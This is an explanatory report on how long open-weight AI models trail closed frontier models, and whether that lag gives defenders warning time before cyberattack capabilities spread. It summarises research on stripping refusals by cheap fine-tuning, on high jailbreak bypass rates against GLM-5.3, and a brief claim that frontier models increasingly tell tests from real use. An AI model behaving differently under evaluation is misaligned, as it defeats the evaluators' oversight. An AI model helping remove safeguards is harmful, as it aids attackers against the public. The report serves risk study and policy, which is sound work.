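# The lag between closed frontier models and open-weight models as warning time

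## Open and closed models, and why the gap between them is treated as a warning

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers that are set during training and determine the model's output for each input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A closed model's developer keeps the weights private, so everyone else uses the model through a service the developer controls, such as a chat application or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

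For several years the most capable models have been closed, and open-weight models have reached the same level some months later. That lag became a security question in 2026, when closed models became sharply better at breaking into computer systems. If open-weight models keep following, anyone will before long be able to download a model with the capabilities testers find in closed models today, and the months in between are time to prepare. A recent example is the lag between Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that appeared in April 2026, and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights later that year.

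### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places models on a scale of access. The scale runs from models that nobody outside the company can use, to models available through an app or an API, to models that customers can fine-tune (train further on their own examples), to models with downloadable weights. A few downloadable models also include the training data and code. Most do not, so "open-weight" is a more accurate term for them than "open source", which people often use for all downloadable models. The step to downloadable weights matters most for misuse, because every request to a less open model passes through computers that the developer or its partners control.

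The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, keep logs, filter harmful requests and answers, close the accounts of people who abuse the service, fix a fault for all users at once, and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of withdrawal. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights later that year and which had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

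Most of those controls end permanently when a model's weights are released. Logs and account bans work only when people use the model through a hosted service. A developer can ship a filter with the weights or publish a corrected version later, but users don't have to run either one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but doesn't affect copies already on private disks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. This is a concession, since several contributors to the framework work at Z.ai, which releases open weights itself.

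After an open-weight model is released, the only safeguards left are those trained into its weights, and some are easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Tse and colleagues report that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo this. One competent team can remove the refusals and republish the model, so other attackers don't need the skill to do it themselves. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, reports that when the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers asked again. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a much more durable safeguard because users cannot reactivate what the model never learned, though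 they can still supply the missing information when running the model.

The developer of a closed model currently holds the controls on it, but those controls can fail. Users find prompts that get past the safeguards, and thieves may steal the weights. In 2023, Meta's Llama appeared online one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

### The argument from lag to warning

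The reasoning runs in four steps.

1. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the most expensive general-purpose models, and those are closed.
2. Tests reveal the abilities there, while the developer still controls access.
3. Open-weight models reach the same level some time later, without the controls.
4. The finding in the closed model is therefore advance notice, and the lag sets a ceiling on how much.

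The first and third steps draw mostly on *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, in which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) examined what happens as computing power for training ("compute") gets cheaper and algorithms need less of it. In their model, an investment of $i$ dollars buys $f_h(i)$ operations, which yield performance $p = f_a(f_h(i))$. Both functions rise over time, so a fixed level of performance costs less each year, which they call the access effect, and a fixed budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. If a dangerous ability appears once $p$ crosses a threshold, the biggest spender reaches it first and has usually moved on to something new by the time smaller spenders get there.

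Their figures allow a rough estimate of the lag. Computation per dollar doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Combined, these amount to about 1.8 doublings a year, so a developer that always spends a tenth of the leader's budget would match the leader's results about 22 months later. The measured lag is far shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives about four months for general capability in May 2026 and six to seven for cyberattack capability in October. Image recognition is an imperfect guide to language models, but the difference is large enough to suggest that cheaper compute only partly explains how open-weight models catch up. Either their makers spend nearly as much as the leaders, or they also gain capabilities in other ways.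 One possibility is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Pilz and colleagues discuss a more direct route, in which a leading developer publishes its own weights and the lag for that model disappears.

The lag gives warning only if closed models lead. They have done so consistently in AISI's cyber testing, which goes back to 2023. This is much less certain for specialised scientific tools, which can be dangerous without being expensive. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the findings of Bengio and colleagues, puts 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools in the high-misuse category, and 61.5% of those are fully open. When an open tool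 is the first to have an ability, there is no closed predecessor to learn from, and people find out about the ability only when the tool is released.

For the lag to provide warning, evaluators must also test for the right capabilities. A researcher who led such testing at OpenAI writes in Lawfare that the field conceived of dangerous-capability evaluations as an "early warning system", and that recent models have triggered it. But evaluators mostly find what they look for, and Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Pilz and colleagues expect some abilities to become apparent only after a model is broadly available, including to malicious users. For such an ability, the lag may exist and still provide no warning, because nobody knew it had begun.

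Pilz and colleagues call the time available to society the "critical period", but they are inconsistent about when it starts. In their summary it starts when a developer discovers the harmful ability, and in their conclusion it starts when the developer discloses it. Between discovery and disclosure only the developer can prepare, because others, such as an electricity company, can't see its internal test results.

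Finally, a six-month lag is useful as warning time only if someone acts during it, and societies can take far longer than that to respond. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They blame such delays on patchy awareness, institutions without the money or skill to respond, and poor coordination between countries.

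### Adaptation instead of non-proliferation

Bernardi and colleagues wrote mainly about this last problem. They describe harm from AI as a sequence in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most policy for advanced AI targets the first two steps, by shaping what developers build and who gets access. Adaptation means taking those two as given and intervening in the later ones. Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff names and addresses harder to collect (avoidance), train people to spot the emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a theft is worth less (remedy).

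To do this well, a society has to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring whether they worked. Early information gives it more time for each round. Bernardi and colleagues also saw a use for the lag itself, since defenders gain an advantage if the best models find and repair software flaws before widely available models can exploit them.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She meant the limited time in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still strengthen their defences. Toner accepts that there is a danger of catastrophic misuse, but she opposes a strict non-proliferation regime, with tracked chips, guarded weights and mandatory safeguards, and disputes the view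 that nothing else can prevent such misuse.

Toner's argument depends on what a policy targets. Enforcing a rule aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at a given date, only requires watching a few enormous computing clusters. With terrorism, the worry is a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. She asks the reader to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of it. Controls on AI, she argues, would likewise become more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* supports the contrast with real nuclear weapons, describing non-proliferation as somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is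 a physical bottleneck, though it still took treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

Toner supports some restrictions. She wants to lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and modestly delaying their spread, and she considers keeping frontier models private a useful way to delay it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether control can be a permanent solution, and her argument on that point is strong.

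She acknowledges that the buffer may not be long enough. Progress could bring several threats at once, critical infrastructure could prove too hard to overhaul, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The shorter lags of 2026 add to the concern. Her tentative list of projects includes a universal flu vaccine and a rework of security practice across critical infrastructure. Neither can be finished in four months, so such work has to start before the particular warning arrives. In some fields, even advance warning may not help much. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one, and they think governments may have to limit the spread of such capabilities in these cases.

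By July 2026 the idea had entered official language. AISI described the lag in cyber capability as "preparation time", a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before the same capabilities might become available without the same safeguards. This description is narrower than Toner's because it concerns only cyberattack, and AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump it saw in Mythos Preview. It also refers only to defenders with access, so a hospital without access would get the warning but could not use those systems to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, helps explain why access matters. In the model, better AI for both attackers and defenders does not help the defender and can hurt, but a period in which only the defender has the newer system does help.

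### What open weights are good for

A longer lag delays the benefits of open-weight models. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so that patient records or legal files never leave the building, and can keep running it without an internet connection. Open-weight models are also often cheaper. Using advertised prices, AISI estimated that Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Attackers benefit from the lower cost too. Researchers need the weights for some work on how models function internally, including part of AISI's safety research, and users can adapt a model to languages and professions that a large vendor has little reason to serve.

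Open models also offer independence, whereas a company that builds on a closed model depends on a supplier that can change the product, raise the price or discontinue it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories by early August, emphasizes this independence and the competition that open models bring. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but replies that closed models are not inherently safe either, since intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. That is true, but it does not answer the objection that released weights cannot be recalled. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest, since they make, host or build on open-weight models, but the worry about concentration is not limited to such companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on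 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models could enable acute misuse if released openly, and that others could hinder science or concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed.

The benefit to security is the hardest to weigh. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can inspect open-weight models, adapt them and run them on their own systems to look for flaws or respond to an intrusion. Some defenders have not been admitted to any closed developer's early-access programme. For them, the open-weight release that ends the warning time may also be the first chance to use a model of that strength.

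## Deciding when a capability has arrived

People who quote a lag often don't define the two dates it is measured between. "Five months behind" could mean that a Chinese developer trained a comparable model five months after an American one, or that such a model became available for anyone to download five months after defenders first heard of the danger. Those intervals can differ by months for the same pair of models, so anyone estimating a lag first has to define a capability's arrival as the date from which it is available to a stated group of people under stated conditions.

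A capability usually has several possible arrival dates. At first, a model with the capability exists only inside the laboratory that trained it. The developer may then give a few vetted users access, and later sell the model to the public with safeguards. At some point a developer, usually a different one, publishes the weights of a comparable model. Later, a model of that strength runs on hardware that ordinary buyers can afford. The first use by attackers is another date, which may come before or after some of the others.

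### The dates between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

An exploit is working code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants. The capability in the central case is building one from start to finish without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could do this at a sophisticated level. In their tests GLM-5.3 succeeded nearly as often, which is the reason to treat the two models as one class.

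| Date in 2026 | Event | Who gained access | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Mythos Preview exists inside Anthropic | Anthropic's staff | – |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Selected defenders | 0 |
| About 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards | About 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai offers GLM-5.3 as a hosted service | Z.ai's users | 129 |
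| 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | 143 |

The lag until the open weights were released is 143 days counted from the first restricted access, and about 80 days counted from the first public access with safeguards.

Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, confirms the April date and that Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release, offering it for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Sources disagree about when in August the GLM-5.3 weights were released. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, says they were on Hugging Face from 28 August, while noze's *GLM-5.3* says Z.ai published them on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. The later date fits better with the two-week delay that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement,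 and the three-day difference hardly changes the result.

Bigger mistakes are easy to make. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) places the release of the previous model, GLM-5.2, in mid-July. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the correct date of 16 June. CAISI had published its test results by 8 July, before the release date SiliconANGLE gives. A one-month error would be a fifth of the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

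The date when a developer first had a model internally is the hardest to find. Mythos Preview existed before Anthropic announced it, and GLM-5.3 existed before 14 August, but outsiders seldom learn how long before. This gap matters little to a company patching its servers, but it distorts estimates of how far one country's developers are behind another's, because a developer that holds back a finished model for testing looks slower than it is.

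GLM-5.2 further complicates the chronology. Cornelißen notes that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and improved on it entirely through post-training, the further training a developer does after the first long phase. So from 16 June, 70 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, anyone could download a model that Z.ai turned into a Mythos-class one within two months. Toner has a similar worry, that a new technique might suddenly improve models people have already downloaded. Few attackers have the skills and data Z.ai used, but for a laboratory as good as Z.ai the capability was arguably within reach in June.

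### What the public received in June

Around 9 June Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview in two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* explains that they are the same model with different access. Mythos 5 went to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, programs that check each prompt for certain subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a prompt, Fable 5 either refuses it or passes it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and notifies the user. Anthropic keeps business customers' data from both versions for 30 days to help catch abuse.

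The public could therefore buy access to the model in June, but classifiers were meant to block its hacking ability. If the classifiers held, GLM-5.3 was the first model to give the general public Mythos-class cyber capability, and by that definition of arrival the open-weight model did not lag behind a closed one. If some users got past the classifiers, they had the capability in June or July and had strong reasons not to reveal the date.

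Another weakness of the 80-day figure is that counting from June measures the time from the public release of one model to the public release of a weaker one. Fable 5 is stronger than Mythos Preview, and Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 behind Fable 5 at exploiting flaws. The figure is still useful to someone who distrusts classifiers, because it measures the time from when a determined member of the public could first have tried to misuse the capability to when nobody could stop them.

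Closed access can also be reversed, unlike a release of weights. The US government temporarily blocked Anthropic from supplying Mythos 5, then allowed it to supply the model to more than 100 US institutions.

### What safeguards change

Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simulated attackers using simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models.

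Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, so the contrast between Claude and GLM-5.3 deserves some caution. Claude withstood simple techniques but might not withstand better ones. Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for security risks, reached a similar view of GLM-5.3, finding that it refused none of the firm's offensive tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

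The bypass rate matters less to the arrival date once the weights are open, because users can then train refusals away. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of doing so for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. The rate matters more for the two weeks when GLM-5.3 was available only as a hosted service. If the hosted version was as easy to bypass as the open weights, the capability arrived on 14 August for anyone willing to let Z.ai see what they were doing.

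In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written shortly after GLM-5.2 came out, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that the risk of exposure held attackers back through nine months in which AI agents became far more useful. An attacker who wanted to use a closed model had to keep opening fake accounts as the developer closed them, and had to coax the model into helping. Even if both worked, the developer had logs that would expose the attacker's methods, goals and targets if anyone later discovered the account. Running GLM-5.2 on private hardware removes this risk.

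On this view, monitoring does more than refusals, and the deterrent disappears on the day the weights are published, however good the safeguards shipped with them. It disappears earlier for lesser capabilities. Saxe is concerned with the ability to carry out long tasks with little supervision, which he dates to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By that standard, open-weight models reached this level on 16 June 2026, a lag of about seven months and some ten weeks before GLM-5.3's weights were published.

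Saxe's evidence for deterrence is thin. He infers it mainly from how little attackers seemed to use the new agents, which could have other causes. He also cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies who ran operations with AI help, so some attackers accepted the risk that Anthropic would detect them, as it did. Deterrence probably works best on people the police can reach and worst on groups that a government protects. One commenter on Saxe's post was surprised that more attackers had not taken up DeepSeek's earlier V4 models, and guessed that such models are still hard to run privately and that the companies hosting them also watch their customers.

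Safeguards on closed models can also fail, in which case the capability arrives before the open weights do. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit ways of getting past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which implies it thinks some may exist. It attributes the difficulty to dual use, since it wants to let defenders scan their own code and an attacker's request can look much the same. A strict filter therefore blocks defenders as well. Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software.

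A capability that people reach by bypassing a closed model's safeguards is more contained than one released in open weights. Few people may know how to bypass the safeguard, and the developer can fix the fault and still has the logs. An estimator should treat the failure as early access for a small, capable group, not as the end of the warning time for everyone.

### What it takes to use downloaded weights

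Other considerations suggest a later date. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that publishing the weights of a Mythos-like model would not by itself give many people its abilities. He wrote that users would also need chips, serving software and a harness, which is the software that lets a model run commands, use tools and keep track of a long job. He roughly guessed that Mythos has about 8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and estimated that running a model of that size would take on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He expected such a release to make the best attackers more capable, but not to enable every teenager to carry out attacks.

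GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Lambert's guess for Mythos, so an open-weight model can come close to a closed one at building exploits without being nearly as large. In Cornelißen's list of available copies, the full version takes up 1,508 gigabytes (GB). Compressed versions use less memory because they store each number less precisely, which lowers quality somewhat.

- An 801 GB copy fits on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 GB each. This is the equipment Saxe had in mind for GLM-5.2, which has the same design. At the price per chip in Lambert's estimate, eight chips would cost about $800 a day, and H200s probably somewhat more.
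- A 467 GB copy just fits on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000.
- The smallest copy is 217 GB, with a marked loss of quality. That is still nearly seven times the memory of the best gaming graphics card.

These sizes show whether a machine can load the model, but not how fast the model would run or how much of its hacking ability remains after the compression.

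Cornelißen concludes that hardware is the main constraint and that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can pay for such a machine could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. This overlooks Saxe's point that the $20 account comes with logs and filters, which an attacker would pay to avoid. Attackers can also rent servers instead of buying hardware, and Saxe expects a black market in which some criminals run open-weight models and sell access to others, much as they now sell stolen passwords and entry into company networks. Hardware of this kind keeps out hobbyists, but a ransomware gang can easily afford it.

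For people with only a home computer, the best evidence is a study by Somala and Emberson, which Epoch AI published in August 2025. They found that the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In practice, these open-weight models had up to 40 billion parameters. With the same lag, a model comparable to Mythos Preview would run on a gaming PC between October 2026 and April 2027.

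That range is probably too early. The study used tests of scientific knowledge, general knowledge and users' preferences, not of hacking. Somala and Emberson also warn that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. GLM-5.3 has nearly 19 times as many parameters as the largest models they counted. Even the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai released at about the same time, has 320 billion parameters.

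Skill is the remaining obstacle, and less of it seems to be needed now. Vonk recounts one of Anthropic's tests, in which a researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. This shows that an expert can now hand over most of the labour, but not that a novice could do the same, because the researcher was a professional who knew what to ask for and could recognise a real result. The cost is also low. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

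An attacker with a working exploit still has to use it against someone. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a Firefox exploit, which the attacker has to put on a website that victims then visit. Earlier in October, he had written that little had visibly changed in the month or more since GLM-5.3's weights came out. By 30 October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun calling "Black October", he mostly stood by this but was "nervous about it".

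His unease shows why the date of first use by attackers is hard to use. Disclosed flaws may surge because defenders are finding them, and an intrusion seldom reveals which model the intruder used, if any. Attackers who run a model privately leave even less evidence. Investigators may establish the date months later or never, and a defender who waits for it has no warning time left.

### Choosing the date

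A workable rule is to identify the people whose use of the capability would change the decision, then date its arrival from when they could first plausibly use it without the controls the decision relies on.

For a hospital deciding when it must patch its systems, the likely attackers are criminal gangs. They can rent hardware and hire skilled people but have some reason to avoid a closed developer's logs, so the relevant date is the publication of the weights, 28 August. The hospital should not add months to that date to allow for the cost of hardware, because $800 a day will not stop a gang that expects a large ransom.

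A ministry worried about a hostile state should choose an earlier date. Such a state can afford any hardware, may be able to get past closed safeguards or steal weights, and may have a comparable model that it has not announced. The ministry therefore cannot be sure, from the public chronology, of any warning time after 7 April.

A police force preparing for large numbers of unskilled offenders can use a later date, when the capability runs on a home computer or criminals sell it as an easy-to-use service. The service could appear much sooner than the capability runs on a home computer, so the force should watch for both.

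A developer deciding whether to sell a closed model to the public has to consider when its own safeguards might fail. For Fable 5, the cautious assumption was that they could fail from the first day.

The starting date depends on whose warning time is being measured. For a Project Glasswing partner, it was 7 April, when they both learned of the model and got access to it. A software maintainer outside the programme learned of it the same day but, unless Anthropic admitted them later, had no model of that class to use for security work until August.

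When the likely attackers are unknown or mixed, the best default arrival date is the day the weights are published. Anyone can establish that date to within a few days, and it is the last point at which a developer can still decide to wait. Any lag figure should state its start and end points, as in "143 days from restricted access to open weights", so that nobody mistakes it for the time until attackers first used the capability.

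## Measuring the lag in general capability

The 143-day lag between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 measures one skill, which testers could compare directly. Most published lags measure general capability, meaning performance across many kinds of task. No announcement marks the day a closed model reached a given level of general capability, so analysts take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first scored as high.

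### The calculation

1. Choose a score that covers open and closed models over the whole period.
2. Take an open-weight model, normally one that beat every open-weight model before it, and note its score $S$ and release date $D$.
3. Find $T$, the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least $S$.
4. The lag is $D - T$.

A lag of five months means that an open-weight model performs about as well as the best closed models did five months before its release. This figure describes the past, but someone who learns of a dangerous ability today wants to know how long open-weight models will take to reach today's level, which nobody can measure until it has happened. A list of completed lags also tends to understate the typical lag, because it leaves out every advance that open-weight models have yet to match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that eleven months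 after OpenAI's o1-preview appeared, no open-weight model had caught up with the o1 models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. A list of completed lags would have omitted that gap.

The choice of score matters more than the arithmetic. A single benchmark rarely lasts long, because strong models soon get nearly everything right, while older models fail almost all of a harder test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for general capability, gets round this by combining many benchmarks in one statistical fit. CAISI (2026) used a similar method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, borrowed from the scoring of school examinations. Each model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$, each question $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of a correct answer is

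$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Since the fit estimates difficulty and capability together, it can put a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 on one scale even if they took few of the same tests.

### Kimi K2.6 as an example

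The lag can be calculated from the table that Epoch AI (2026) published with its May estimate. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and has an ECI score of 151.6. The earliest closed model with at least that score is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1 came out earlier but score only about 150. The lag is therefore 153 days, or 5.0 months.

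A small change in K2.6's score can change the estimated lag by months. Epoch's confidence interval for the score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, the first closed model to match K2.6 is GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and the lag is 8.4 months. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, scored only 0.3 points below the low end. If it had scored that much higher, the lag would be 10.3 months. At the high end, K2.6 would have no lag, because the first closed model to score that high, GPT-5.5 Pro, came out three days after it.

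A range of zero to eight months overstates the uncertainty. The closed models' scores are uncertain too, and some of the error is probably shared across models, since nearly all recent models in the table have intervals that extend much further up than down. A shared error may shift the scores without changing the models' order, so Epoch compares models within the same fit. It resamples the benchmark results many times, refits the index each time, and counts how often the open-weight model scores higher.

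### Averages and points

Epoch's headline figure of four months is shorter than K2.6's lag because Epoch calculated it differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date is that day's gap, and four months is the average of the daily gaps.

An average over days includes the wait between open-weight releases, which makes it longer than a lag measured on release day. K2.6 was 5.0 months behind when it came out and 6.3 months behind by 28 May, because Epoch's table has no better open-weight model in between. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April but has no ECI score there. Epoch's test for catching up shortens the average. An open-weight model passes if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the refitted indexes, so a model that loses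 in 94 out of 100 still counts as caught up. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright, the average rose to six months.

Both numbers are defensible. The closed models' lead had been statistically clear for four months, but six months is the better guess at how long it had existed. A reader who sees only "four months" will probably think the lead had existed for just that long.

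Epoch also reports the gap in points between the best closed and best open-weight scores on the same day. It averaged 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. This gap can grow without any change in the lag of a given open-weight model. On the day of K2.6's release, the closed leader was GPT-5.4 Pro and the gap was 6.1 points. Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to 7.8, although K2.6 still matched the closed models of November. The gap in points is the better measure of how much stronger a defender's closed model is than an attacker's open-weight one at a given moment, but converting it to time requires dividing by the pace of progress. The closed frontier rose by 9.3 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or 1.1 points a month. At that pace, 8 points correspond to a little over seven months, which is closer to Epoch's stricter estimate than to its headline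 estimate.

Points from different editions of the index are not comparable. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months and about 7 points, which it described as similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. That difference was about 6 points in the October table but less than 3 in the May table, because refitting the index with new results raised o3's score while GPT-5's stayed at 150. The rise in the reported lag from 7 points to 8 may therefore mean very little. The rise from three months to four should also be interpreted cautiously, because the October figure is an average over almost three years, from January 2023, and the May figure covers five months.

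### One model, several lags

Estimates of the lag for the same model can differ by a factor of four, most clearly for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The scores DeepSeek reported put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, is another source of low figures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies the $D - T$ formula to that index for 23 models, each the best open-weight model when it came out. The lags range from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, to 2.2 months for V4 Pro.

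| Open-weight model | Basis of the score | Comparable closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Artificial Analysis index | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | ECI | o1-preview | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own report | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | about 8 |
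| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |

The two results for DeepSeek V3 come from the same formula, so they differ only because the scores do. The Artificial Analysis series scores every model, however old, on the current version of its index, which uses tests that are hard for today's models. Old models all score near the bottom, where their order is noisy. The series' notes acknowledge this for models from 2023 and exclude one small model from early 2024 that scored implausibly high. On ECI, which also uses tests from the older models' time, V3 scores six points higher than Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed model to match V3 is o1-preview, from September 2024.

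V4 Pro's 2.2-month lag also depends on how the index ranks closed models. The index matches V4 Pro to Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Anthropic model from February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, which was released three months before Sonnet 4.6, scores less than one point higher on ECI, so by that ranking an open-weight model exactly as good as Sonnet 4.6 would have a lag of 5.2 months. No index can reliably rank two models that close, but their order changes the lag by three months.

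CAISI's figures compare American models with Chinese ones, whether or not their weights are open. This changes little in practice, since the best Chinese models it tested had open weights. Different indexes can also rank different open-weight models first. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released that November. On ECI, it scores 0.2 points less than a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July, so a series of the best open-weight models based on ECI would leave it out.

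### Public and private tests

Most of the remaining disagreement over V4 Pro comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, gave each field equal weight, and fixed the list before seeing any results. Two of the nine were not publicly downloadable. One was PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps secret, and which tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The other was the restricted question set of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

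| Benchmark | Access to the questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning) | Restricted | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro is almost level with Opus 4.6 on the first three and far behind on the rest. Targeted training is one explanation. Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on problems that closely resemble the questions, without copying any of them. The score then overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar work. In the formula, this raises $S$, which moves $T$ to a later date and shortens the lag. Closed developers do this too, so only the difference between the two groups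 matters. Epoch thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do it more aggressively, and warns that its estimate may therefore understate the gap.

The hacking row complicates this account. Its questions are public, yet V4 Pro does badly on it. DeepSeek did not include that benchmark in its report, so it may have had little reason to train for it, but the test is also hard, as are the two with hidden questions. On the science and mathematics tests, strong models are already close to the maximum score. In CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, that model, V4 Pro and Mythos Preview all scored 95% or more on three mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview on one of them. Any two strong models will get similar scores on such tests, whether or not anyone trained for them, so an average that includes many of these tests will show a short lag.

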